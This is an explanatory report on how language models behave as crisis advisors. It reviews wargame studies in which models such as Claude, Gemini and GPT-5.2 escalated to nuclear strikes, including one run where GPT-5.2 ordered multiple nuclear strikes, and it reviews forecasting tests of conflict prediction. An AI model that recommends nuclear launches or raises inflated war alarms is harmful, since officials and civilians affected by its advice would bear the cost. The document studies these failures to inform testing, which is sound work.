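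Existing human games cannot easily fill the gap. The largest series described here, the Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, involved 580 players in 115 teams between 2017 and 2020. It examined how weaknesses in the computer systems that control nuclear weapons affect decisions in a crisis. Each team wrote plans for two separate scenarios, a land grab and a crisis that the Hoover Institution describes as "on the brink of nuclear war". No opponent responded to the plans and nobody determined their outcomes, so the series can show how many teams planned to use nuclear weapons but not how many crises would have ended in nuclear war.

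Lamparth and Solopova and their colleagues gave people and models the same choices, so their results are the most useful for judging whether models are unusually aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues found models more cautious than experts about firing first but more willing to rely on an AI weapon. Solopova and colleagues found that both models and students escalated. Neither result supports a uniform correction, such as halving any risk of war a model reports.

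Payne's tournament does contain real forecasts, because each model had to predict its opponent's next action before choosing its own. On average, Claude's predictions were only 6 points too high, while Gemini's were 55 points too high and GPT-5.2's were 43 points too low. These averages are hard to interpret, since 50 points covers five steps between a border raid and all-out conventional war but less than one step near the top of the scale. Still, although all three models escalated readily, they did not share a tendency to expect too much escalation from their opponents.

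The largest errors included both missed escalations and false alarms. Between 6% and 11% of each model's predictions were at least 200 points below what the opponent did. Near the end of one deadline game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered multiple nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini was predicting another language model under artificial rules, so this is weak evidence of how well it would predict a government, but it shows that a model can be quick to use force and still fail to predict a nuclear attack.

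## Why the models escalate: training text, tuning or game design

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate so readily in wargames. Some attribute it to the training text, some to the tuning that companies do afterwards, and some suspect the design of the games. Anyone building a crisis advisor needs to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. Better training data won't help much if the instructions are causing the escalation, and careful instructions may fail if the model has learned from its training text that crises end badly.

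### What each explanation predicts

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer training text as a plausible explanation for why the models escalate, but do not test it. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames on nuclear decisions tend to start when leaders are already considering nuclear use. Much less has been written about how to stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes, or how to live with a defeat. Public doctrine adds to the imbalance, because a government that wants to deter an attack has to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than it may really be, and its officials’ private doubts seldom reach a training set.

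If the models escalate because of their training text, models from different companies should all do so, since they learned from much the same writing. Anything that steers a model towards a different part of that writing, such as the language it works in, should also change how much it escalates. Further training on calmer cases should reduce escalation.

Companies usually tune a model after it has learned from text. When they tune it on human feedback, people rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds they liked more common. Payne suspects that this explains why GPT-5.2 held back in his open-ended nuclear games. Raters reward diplomatic language, so the model may have learned to avoid escalation even when that meant losing. On his account, tuning sets a high threshold for escalation, but a model may still cross it when it faces a deadline and certain defeat. He adds that he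 cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie credit him with the opposite idea, that human feedback makes models escalate. His view does overlap with theirs, since one possible reason he gives for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons is Cold War writing that treats small ones as usable.

Payne's hypothesis predicts that a tuned model will be calmer than the same model before tuning, and that its restraint will weaken under pressure.

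League and Dawson suspect that the models escalate because of how the games are designed, particularly the goals that designers give the players. If they are right, the same model should behave very differently when the goals or rules change, and people should escalate in the same games too.

All of these could be partly true. Tuning might hold back a tendency that came from the text until a game rewards it.

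### The border dispute that stayed calm until the goal changed

League and Dawson's AI players avoided war until the third version of the game, when the analysts told one side, Red, to settle the border dispute on its own terms. In the first two versions, the players set their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations in the first version but not in the second, even though Red had by then gained new tactical nuclear weapons.

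The evidence is three cases with a few runs each. If a game really ended in nuclear use half the time, three runs would show none of it one time in eight. The contrast with Payne's tournament is even harder to interpret because the two set-ups differ in at least two ways. Payne gave his players goals and a menu of moves, whereas League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves and, in the first two versions, chose their own goals. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered. Comparing their second version with their third is cleaner, since the new goal is the only change they report, but that comparison still rests on a handful of games.

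A little evidence suggests that the list of options matters less than the goal. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options and write their own, the models wrote 40 alternatives across the benchmark's four subjects. For 28 of them, at least one of two expert reviewers judged the alternative closest to the option the same model usually picked from the list. Of the other 12, eight were milder and four were more forceful. These were single decisions, though, and the list might matter more over a long game.

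Payne's materials contain strong pressure to escalate. All seven of his scenario briefings warn of heavy costs for losing or backing down. In one, three allies will reconsider their security ties if the state looks weak. In another, defeat means the imprisonment or execution of the leadership. These warnings make it less surprising that no model ever chose a concession. The scoring also favored escalation. A threat to destroy cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one.

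### One model in different games

An earlier experiment by the same researcher provides some of the best support for the design explanation. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) asked five models whether to negotiate, match a rival's move or escalate. Negotiating guaranteed half a point of control over the disputed area or trade route, matching gave a 50% chance of one point, and escalating gave a 25% chance of two, so all three were worth half a point on average. Half of the prompts described the situation as a possible gain and half as a possible loss.

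Across three English scenarios, the models chose to escalate in one of 720 valid decisions. The wording did affect their choices in the border dispute, where they matched the rival's move in 75% of decisions when they stood to lose and 32% when they stood to gain. They still almost never took the long shot, though they took it 86% of the time in a sports scenario where a losing team faced the same odds.

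This counts against a simple version of the text explanation. If models had learned to escalate from strategic writing, military wording should have made them bolder than sporting wording did, but it made them far more careful. Payne thinks words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" led the models to act as responsible statesmen. Panda and Reddie could reply that their argument is about nuclear writing, and that these scenarios involved no nuclear weapons.

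Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4 in both studies. It chose to escalate at most once in the three English scenarios, but it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in most of its games in the nuclear tournament. Its training text and tuning had not changed, so the difference must come from the tasks Payne gave it. Those tasks differ in many ways, including the opponent, the number of turns and the reward for escalating, so the comparison can't show which one caused the change in behavior.

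Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, changed one feature at a time. Two copies of a model each chose, round after round, to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The best outcome for a player was to attack while the other held back, and the worst was the reverse. Lasting peace was better for both than a mutual attack. Chupilkin ran four models 20 times in each version:

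| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with public messages allowed | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Every version stopped after ten rounds if nobody attacked, so the last version changed only whether the players knew this. Anthropic's Sonnet went from no wars in 20 games to war in all 20. This comparison isolates the effect of a known end, which Payne's deadline games could not do. Attacking is also the textbook game theory solution when both players know which round is last. In that round there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better move. Both players can foresee this, so they have no peace to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The models were arguably solving the game correctly,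 but a real crisis rarely has a last day that both sides know in advance.

The models' behavior also changed from one game to another. In Payne's open-ended games, Claude was relentless and GPT-5.2 was passive. Across all versions of Chupilkin's game, GPT-5 went to war in 96% of games and Sonnet in 33%. Differences between model versions may explain some of the reversal, but a ministry that chose the more peaceful model based on one study could end up with the one that was more warlike in the other.

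Newer models also respond to how a game presents the situation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a game about the sovereignty of Greenland. All eight escalated more often when prompts primed them for coercion. The paper counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so the result is weak evidence about nuclear use.

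### One game in different languages and models

Game design cannot be the whole explanation, because models behave differently in the same game. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns. In the classroom simulations used by Solopova and colleagues, severity rose much more between rounds for Mistral than for Qwen.

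Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* kept the game the same and changed the language. A model advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed state competing with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so the model made only the final decision. The prompt stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Each percentage below comes from 30 runs.

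| Launch rate, English → Japanese | Alpha losing | Tied | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The other four models launched in at least 79% of runs in both languages. A launch guaranteed victory and had no downside, so they may have launched so often partly because they were following the instruction to win.

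Game design alone can't explain Sonnet's fall from 93% to 17%, because the rules, goals and history were the same. Training text could explain it if Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. When Alpha was already winning, Sonnet used words about morality, human cost or excessive force in 80% of its Japanese explanations and 43% of its English ones. It launched in 1 of the 13 English runs where it used such words and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Tuning could also explain the fall, since companies may tune their models more thoroughly in some languages than in others. The experiment can't show how much of the fall came from training text and how much from tuning.

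Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts, which might have changed their tone. To check, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. In the winning scenario, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With the English prompt and no such instruction, it had launched in 40%. Telling the model to reason in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, therefore more than doubled the launch rate. A staff officer could easily add such an instruction without suspecting that it mattered.

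Payne found the opposite when he repeated his border dispute in French. The models escalated in 12 of 245 decisions, compared with none of 240 in English. So models are not always calmer outside English.

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, changing only the name of the state changed how often models chose a nuclear option. Training text about each state's policy may also explain this. The researchers reviewed a sample of answers by hand, and a quarter of those advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. This supports Panda and Reddie's point that public doctrine shapes what models do, but it also shows that doctrine can make models more restrained.

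The closest comparison for tuning comes from the eight-nation game by Rivera and colleagues, in which GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack but its untuned version, GPT-4-Base, often did. This fits Payne's view that tuning restrains models. It also supports Panda and Reddie's view, because GPT-4-Base had learned from text alone. However, untuned models follow instructions less reliably, so some of those attacks may have been errors. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, both obsolete.

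### What a setting or a sentence can change

Elbaum and Panter tried simple remedies for escalation in a variant of the same eight-nation game. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. Some remedies lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and others added a few dozen words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

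| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

At a temperature near zero, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. The lower score therefore suggests that this model's most likely answers were milder than its average ones, and that much of the violence came from less likely choices. That doesn't fit well with the idea that training text made escalation the model's default response.

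Adding facts about escalation to the prompt barely lowered the score, while an instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by more than half. This gives some support to League and Dawson, since the instruction in effect gave the model another goal. The comparison isn't a fair test of Panda and Reddie's explanation, because fifty words in a prompt can't replace thousands of training documents.

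The states still escalated even with the most effective prompt, with an average score of 6.5 on the final day, compared with 11.1 without the prompt. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer states achieved their aims, and they point out that some escalation is desirable. An advisor's lower score might reflect better judgement or just a habit of recommending less force. An advisor that always looks for a peaceful explanation of events could also miss a coming attack.

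### An experiment that would decide

The evidence so far suggests that game design causes the largest swings in escalation, and that training text and tuning affect how readily a particular model responds to the design. But much of this evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in several ways at once. League and Dawson propose a direct test using one scenario and one model, fixed so that the company cannot update it halfway through. The researchers would create four versions of the game by either giving the players a goal or letting them choose one, and either offering a menu of moves or letting them write their own. People who do not know which version a move came from would grade every move on the same scale.

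League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred games would be enough, which seems about right. With 90 games in each of the four versions, or 360 in all, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of games that reach nuclear use. They would need more games to detect smaller effects, or to test whether a menu matters only when the players also have a fixed goal.

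This first stage can show whether game design matters but not what the training text contributes. To test the text's effect, researchers would need a model whose weights they can download and train further. They would train one copy on accounts of contained crises, a second on accounts of crises that escalated, and a third on unrelated text of the same length. The two sets of crisis accounts should match in period, length and style, so that they differ mainly in how the crises end. All three copies would then play the four versions. Researchers could also test Payne's hypothesis by running the original model before and after its human-feedback tuning.

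Suppose that a ministry wants to train its advisor on transcripts of old wargames, which are plentiful and full of expert reasoning. The results would tell it different things:

| Result | What it would mean for the ministry's advisor |
|---|---|
| A given goal increases escalation in every copy | The transcripts partly record what designers told players to want. The ministry should keep each game's goals with its transcript and test the advisor under several sets of instructions. |
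| A menu increases escalation in every copy | Transcripts of menu games would make the listed moves look more natural than they are. The ministry should prefer free-form games and let the advisor write its own options. |
| The copy trained on escalating crises is more violent in all four versions | The transcripts could teach escalation whatever the instructions say. The ministry should add many contained incidents or leave the transcripts out. |
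| That copy is more violent only when it has a given goal | The advisor might look safe in neutral tests and escalate once an officer gives it an objective. The ministry should test it with the objectives that officers really use. |
| The model is much more violent before tuning than after | Training on transcripts might wear away the restraint that tuning added. The ministry should repeat its safety tests after that training. |

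If none of these changes made much difference, the next possible causes to check would be the deadline, the scoring and the briefing, all of which pushed towards escalation in Payne's games.

The experiment would need one more measurement to be useful for forecasting. Before each game, the researchers should ask every copy how likely each of several real incidents was to escalate, using incidents too recent to be in its training data. A copy trained on escalating crises might order more strikes in the game and still give sensible probabilities, or it might play cautiously but overestimate the chance of escalation. Developers who train forecasting models on violent news risk that overestimation, and they could not detect it by counting moves in a wargame.

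## Whether AI forecasters overpredict conflict

Forecasting tests are the most direct evidence on whether AI advisors overpredict escalation, and their results are mixed. In a test of two older models across 22 countries, one raised far too many alarms, and the other missed every escalation in the countries with the most press coverage. Newer AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on average across all subjects, but that average can hide a large error on questions about war.

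### Two older models and 22 countries

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o to predict whether a country's deaths from armed conflict over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The countries ranged from Sudan and Ukraine to Poland, which had almost no conflict. For each prediction, the model received only the country's name and the dates. The test covered 30 months for each country, or 660 cases in total, and deaths passed the threshold in 132 (20%).

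For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on earlier months from the same countries. Its inputs were eleven features of the 30 days before each forecast, such as the number of deaths and whether they were rising, and did not include the country's name. Nemkova then reran both language models with the number of violent events in three earlier months added to the question. The counts below are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

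| Forecaster | Predicted escalation | Correct predictions | Escalations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 456 of 660 (69%) | 110 (24%) | 22 of 132 |
| GPT-4o | 273 (41%) | 68 (25%) | 64 |
| Regression | 256 (39%) | 78 (30%) | 54 |
| Llama with event counts | 201 (30%) | 42 (21%) | 90 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 154 (23%) | 24 (16%) | 108 |

Someone who picked cases at random as likely to escalate would be right 20% of the time, so none of these forecasters was impressive. The regression had the highest F1, a score that rewards catching escalations and penalizes false alarms, at 0.40. Llama scored 0.37, and GPT-4o did about as well as predicting escalation every time, which scores 0.33.

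Nemkova also grouped the countries by how many English-language news articles each violent event attracted, from 0.3 in Myanmar to 64 in Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. In the four with the most, GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

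Nemkova concludes that the models categorize conflicts instead of forecasting them, and the results for individual countries support this. Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so for 14. An official who gets a "yes" every month about Burkina Faso learns that the country is violent, which they already knew, but not which months will be worse.

GPT-4o's five misses seem less serious given that it got the other 115 cases in that group right. Half of the 120 cases came from Poland and Belarus, where deaths never passed the threshold. A careful forecaster who put the chance of passing the threshold at 4% in every case would also have answered "no" to all 120 questions.

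For the same reason, yes-or-no answers can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster who correctly gives every case a 20% chance of escalation could answer "no" each time because escalation is unlikely, or "yes" each time because a miss would do serious harm. Even the regression predicted escalation about twice as often as it happened, because Nemkova weighted its training data to give escalations and quiet months equal total weight. Llama's 69% is therefore how often it predicted escalation, not its estimate of the risk, and measuring how far it overstated the risk would require probabilities.

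Llama warned most about the countries with the least coverage per event. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that models learn to expect war from violent news, since the conflicts with the most coverage should then attract the most false alarms. Coverage per event is an awkward measure, though, because a country with very many violent events will have few articles for each. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study, but was only in the middle group. Llama predicted escalation there in all 30 months and was right in three.

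The event counts brought the models' warning rates closer to the actual escalation rate of 20% but made their forecasts worse. With the counts, GPT-4o predicted escalation in 23% of cases, but its warnings were right less often than random picks would have been. A ministry that checked only the warning rate would have approved the change. The counts helped only in the most heavily covered countries, where GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had missed without them.

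Nemkova attributes the failure to how language models interpret numbers. This may be right, but the comparison with the regression was uneven. The regression had deaths from the latest 30 days, while the language models had only event counts from the three months before that. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, an earlier paper by Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), gave GPT-4 more information, in the form of news summaries and weekly death counts. With these, its average error in predicting monthly deaths fell from 176 to 97 in Iran but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia. The paper reports identical results for Israel under two different models, so its figures need some caution.

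Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and their developers have released much stronger models since. Nemkova warns that the pattern may not hold for models that reason at length before answering or that receive worked examples.

### A news archive chosen for violence

Croicu and von der Maase (2025) studied the effect of violent news more directly in *From newswire to nexus*, by training language models on news about pairs of armed opponents, such as a government and a rebel group. The models used a month of articles to forecast whether fighting between the two would rise, fall, hold steady or be absent.

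The archive came from a search for articles that contained words such as "killed", "wounded" or "massacre". The search returned 2.16 million articles from 2015 to early 2023, including many about disease and sport. A filter then kept only those about the 25 pairs of opponents with the most coverage. A report on peace talks could enter the archive only if it also mentioned someone being hurt.

Croicu and von der Maase's best models clearly beat a benchmark based on each conflict's previous year when forecasting one month ahead. They were somewhat better than the benchmark at three months and barely better at six. One of these models has separate average precision scores for rising and falling violence. Average precision is higher when a model ranks the months in which the change happened above the months in which it did not.

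| Outcome | Share of test cases, one month ahead | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence rises | 51% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Violence falls | 33% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Croicu and von der Maase think the archive is the most likely reason for the gap between the two rows. The search favoured reports of fighting and left out much of what precedes a lull, such as negotiations and power-sharing deals. They reject the explanation that rising violence was more common, because the two outcomes were fairly balanced.

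They dismiss that explanation too quickly. Ranking cases at random gives an average precision of about the outcome's share of cases, here 0.51 for rising violence and 0.33 for falling violence. At one month, the model therefore beat chance by 9 points on rising violence and 13 on falling violence, so it may not have been worse at forecasting lulls. Average precision also depends only on the order of the forecasts, so doubling every probability would leave the score unchanged. This result therefore can't show overprediction.

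The news archive is still a plausible cause. A version of the model with more articles about events other than fighting did slightly better at three of the four time steps, which included the current month. The obvious next test would be to find articles by searching for the armed groups' names, without violent keywords, but licensing restrictions on news archives prevented Croicu and von der Maase from trying it.

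Fighting was also rising in half of the archive's test cases, because the researchers chose opponents who were already often in the news. A crisis advisor that has learned from such an archive to expect escalation half the time will start with far too high an estimate of the risk when an official asks about a collision at sea.

### Statistical systems expect more of the same

Statistical warning systems have a different weakness. The best known, ViEWS (the Violence and Impact Early-Warning System), combines many models of political violence. According to Croicu and von der Maase, such systems are good at identifying dangerous places and following violence that has already begun, but much worse at forecasting new wars, sudden escalation and the end of fighting.

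The weakness comes from the models' reliance on past violence, which supplies up to 90% of their explanatory power, so a model usually scores best by forecasting little change. Croicu and von der Maase report that most of the leading entries in forecasting competitions failed to outperform a benchmark that only resampled each conflict's recent past. They are promoting an alternative, but their criticism seems plausible, since such a model has no recent deaths to extrapolate from when two countries have been at peace for twenty years.

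A system built this way would probably have forecast a low risk of conflict after the Hainan collision in 2001, and an equally low risk in the last week before a war between neighbours that had been at peace. It suits a ministry that wants to know where existing fighting will continue. A language model could add information from reports of events that precede any deaths, such as an ultimatum or a mobilization order. The one-month results from the news archive suggest that such text contains useful signals, although they fade within six months.

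### Level with the best human forecasters, on average

AI systems have a much better record on general forecasting questions than Llama and GPT-4o had on conflict. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents search the news and forecast separately. Another agent looks into their disagreements, and a formula then moves the combined forecast away from 50%.

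The system was tested against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench, a set of questions about politics, economics and other subjects. Both were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% earns 0.25. The system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference small enough to be chance. On harder questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, the system scored 0.1258, worse than the market prices at 0.1106.

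*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, objects that the result against superforecasters came from questions whose answers were already known, so the searches could have returned later news. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such news. Their score barely changed under pessimistic assumptions about the affected questions.

For a crisis advisor, the most important finding by Alur and colleagues is that language models hedge towards 50%. A model might give 60% to an event whose probability should be 85%. The same hedging would overstate the risk of rare events such as war, so an advisor could raise false alarms even if nobody had trained it on violent text. The formula that Alur and colleagues use to correct for hedging would cut a raw forecast of 10% to about 2%. However, they took the strength of the correction from earlier research on forecasting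 in general, and it would also cut a justified 30% to 19%, so it may not suit wars.

Newer systems have done better still. ForecastBench now scores models on questions whose answers are not yet known, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on adjusting for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, the company that organizes superforecasters, disputes the claim, though it has an obvious interest. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points to another ForecastBench leaderboard, where superforecasters lead the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets.

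The newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), reports that ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. Only the best systems matched the professionals, though, as a team of all 274 AI entrants lost by 12 points.

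These scores can't show whether AI systems overpredict war. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench generates some of its questions from a database of armed conflict and others from sources such as Yahoo Finance, and the overall score combines them. Suppose that 5% of the questions were about possible wars, that 3% of those wars happened, and that a model gave each one a 15% probability. This fivefold exaggeration would worsen the model's overall Brier score by only about 0.0007, a fifth of the gap between the AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters.

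An official may also need conditional forecasts, which these tests barely cover. Recommendations depend on forecasts of this kind, such as how much the risk of war would change if one side reinforced its border. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions but lists conditional questions as an open problem.

How officials phrase a question can also affect the accuracy of the forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared direct questions with requests to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. Most of the 12 models were less accurate when they wrote the scene, and the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. Officers who have a model narrate a crisis and treat the ending as a forecast may be getting a worse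 answer than if they had asked directly.

### Five newer models and the war with Iran

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) followed the start of the war between Iran and a US–Israeli coalition. They put 42 questions to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026. Each time, the models were meant to see only news from before that moment. The averages below are calculated from the paper's scores for each question.

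| Question | Date | Average probability | Happened by mid-March |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes on Iranian territory | 27 February | 81% | Yes |
| Britain directly involved | 1 March | 35% | No |
| Iran leaves its nuclear non-proliferation commitments | 2 March | 82% | No |
| Use of nuclear weapons | 2 March | 9% | No |

The models correctly rated the strikes as likely, but they badly overestimated the chance that Iran would abandon its treaty commitments, which Gemini put at 95%. Li and colleagues think the models gave too little weight to how long states keep such commitments even when their survival is at stake. Within the same week, the models underestimated another kind of escalation, the length of the war. Their early answers predicted rapid containment, and later ones shifted towards a longer conflict as the fighting spread.

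The 9% for nuclear use also looks high. A forecaster who gave 9% to every such war would expect a nuclear strike in about one of every eleven, but nuclear-armed states have fought many wars since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. The wording may have raised the estimate, since the question was whether nuclear weapons "could" be used.

This test provides little evidence about false alarms because it covers a single crisis that did become a war. A model that expected the worst in every crisis would have done well on many of the questions. The news given to the models also contained hints, including a February article that quoted a 90% chance of military action, so their 81% may partly reflect other people's forecasts.

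Some later news also leaked in. Claude's answer about whether Iran would retaliate was supposed to use only news available on 28 February, but it mentions a new supreme leader whose appointment Li and colleagues date to 3 March. It also cites Iranian missile strikes on US bases that had already happened, so its 95% estimate was only partly a forecast. The most likely cause is that news sites updated old articles without changing their dates, which could have affected the other answers too.

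### From civil wars to incidents between states

Apart from the Iran study, the evidence about conflict mostly concerns violence within countries. Nemkova counted deaths in each country regardless of who was fighting, and the opponents in the news archive included militias and separatist movements. Advising on international incidents is a different problem in several ways.

Escalation occurred in 20% of Nemkova's cases and 51% of those in the news archive, but only about 5% of recorded confrontations between states go on to kill 1,000 soldiers. If Llama's error rates stayed the same at a base rate of 5%, only about 6% of its warnings would be right, compared with 24% in Nemkova's test. The 6% is only an illustration, because the error rates might well change.

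The useful evidence differs too, because recent deaths drive the statistical forecasts but many incidents between states begin with no deaths. Nemkova's definition of escalation doesn't work in such cases, since 130% of zero is zero and a single death would count as escalation. Monthly data is also too infrequent to track a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which would appear only as a sharp rise in deaths. Even the course of a long war may differ, as Clauset and colleagues found for the largest wars.

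The tendency to judge a conflict by the country's name is more likely to carry over. It seems to come from how a model uses its general knowledge, and the state's name had a similar influence in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. An advisor with this tendency would probably raise false alarms about India and Pakistan, whose past wars appear often in its training text, and miss a war between two states with a peaceful history.

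A ministry can test for this with little effort before it has any record of real forecasts. It could describe the same border clash to the advisor twice, once with both armies mobilizing and once with both returning to barracks, and see how much the probability changes. It could then keep the details fixed and change the names of the two states. Some difference between pairs of states is reasonable, because some rivals do fight more often. But if changing the names shifts the forecast a lot and changing the mobilization barely shifts it, the advisor is relying more on which states are involved than on what they are doing, as Llama did with Burkina Faso.

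## Setting the probability for one incident and correcting a biased model

Before asking any AI, a ministry can estimate the chance that an incident will escalate. It starts from how often similar incidents escalated and adjusts for what is different about this one. The same arithmetic can correct a model trained on too many escalations, but only if the ministry knows what mix of cases the developers used.

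### Write the question

A usable question about escalation names a starting level, a target level and a deadline. "Will this get worse?" names none of these, so it is too vague to answer or score. Suppose soldiers from two neighbouring states exchange fire across a disputed border on 1 March, and two of them die. A usable question would be "Now that at least one soldier has died, will fighting between these two states kill 1,000 or more soldiers by 30 May?"

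The starting level determines which past cases are comparable. The forecast should target the outcome the official is worried about, such as air strikes. The deadline also has to stay fixed. If the ministry asks again on 30 April and nothing has happened since the first estimate, only 30 days remain and the new estimate should usually be lower.

### Choose a comparison group

The comparison group is the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. A group that matches the incident more closely is better, but every added condition leaves fewer cases. In the table below, the sizes of the two large groups come from Gibler and Miller's data on confrontations, and the other figures are invented.

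| Comparison group | Cases | Reached 1,000 deaths within 90 days | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confrontations | 1,881 | 58 | 3% |
| Confrontations with at least one military death | 578 | 58 | 10% |
| Fatal border clashes between neighbours that had fought a war before | 12 | 3 | 25% |

The 3% is the wrong starting point because most of those confrontations killed nobody, and the ministry already knows that two soldiers are dead. The 10% and the 25% are both defensible. The 10% comes from 578 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 13%, while the 25% comes from only 12 cases and has an interval of about 5% to 57%.

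The team should choose its groups before it looks at their rates. Otherwise, people can keep changing the conditions until the rate matches how likely they already think war is. The official should see both rates, because the gap between 10% and 25% is a fair measure of how much the answer depends on judgement.

### Pull a small group's rate towards the larger group's

Three escalations in 12 cases could easily be bad luck, but ignoring them would waste the closest evidence available. A standard compromise is to add some imaginary cases to the small group and assume that they escalated at the larger group's rate:

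adjusted rate = (escalations in the small group + *m* × the larger group's rate) ÷ (cases in the small group + *m*)

Here *m* is the number of imaginary cases. With *m* = 50, the adjusted rate is (3 + 50 × 0.10) ÷ (12 + 50) = 8 ÷ 62, or 13%. If the small group had 30 escalations in 120 cases, also 25%, the adjusted rate would be 21%, because the real cases would outnumber the imaginary ones.

The 50 is a judgement too. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses it similarly, to decide how far to trust a correction fitted to one small category of forecasting questions. In the border example, using 50 means assuming that the true rates of small groups like this one typically lie about four percentage points from 10%. If they typically lie ten points away, the right *m* is about 8 and the adjusted rate is 19%. A team can roughly estimate the spread by comparing the rates of several small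 groups in its data.

### Update on the evidence

The next step is to adjust for what has happened in this incident, which is easiest with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is in cases that escalate than in cases that do not. The new probability equals the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

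The confrontation data can show that the rule works. By the low death estimates, 79 of the 1,881 confrontations reached 1,000 deaths and 1,802 did not, so the starting odds are 79 ÷ 1,802, or 0.044. All 79 had at least one death, as did 499 (28%) of the others. The likelihood ratio for a first death is therefore 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.158, which is a probability of 14%. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 79 of the 578 fatal confrontations reached 1,000 deaths.

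Choosing a narrower group and updating on evidence are two ways of using the same fact, so a team that does both counts that fact twice. The ministry in the example started from the escalation rate for fatal confrontations, so the soldiers' deaths are not a reason to raise its estimate again.

Mobilization would be new evidence. Suppose that one side had mobilized within three days in 60% of the fatal confrontations that escalated and in 20% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and a mobilization would raise the ministry's estimate from 13% to 31%. It would raise an unadjusted rate of 10% to 25%, and an unadjusted rate of 25% to 50%.

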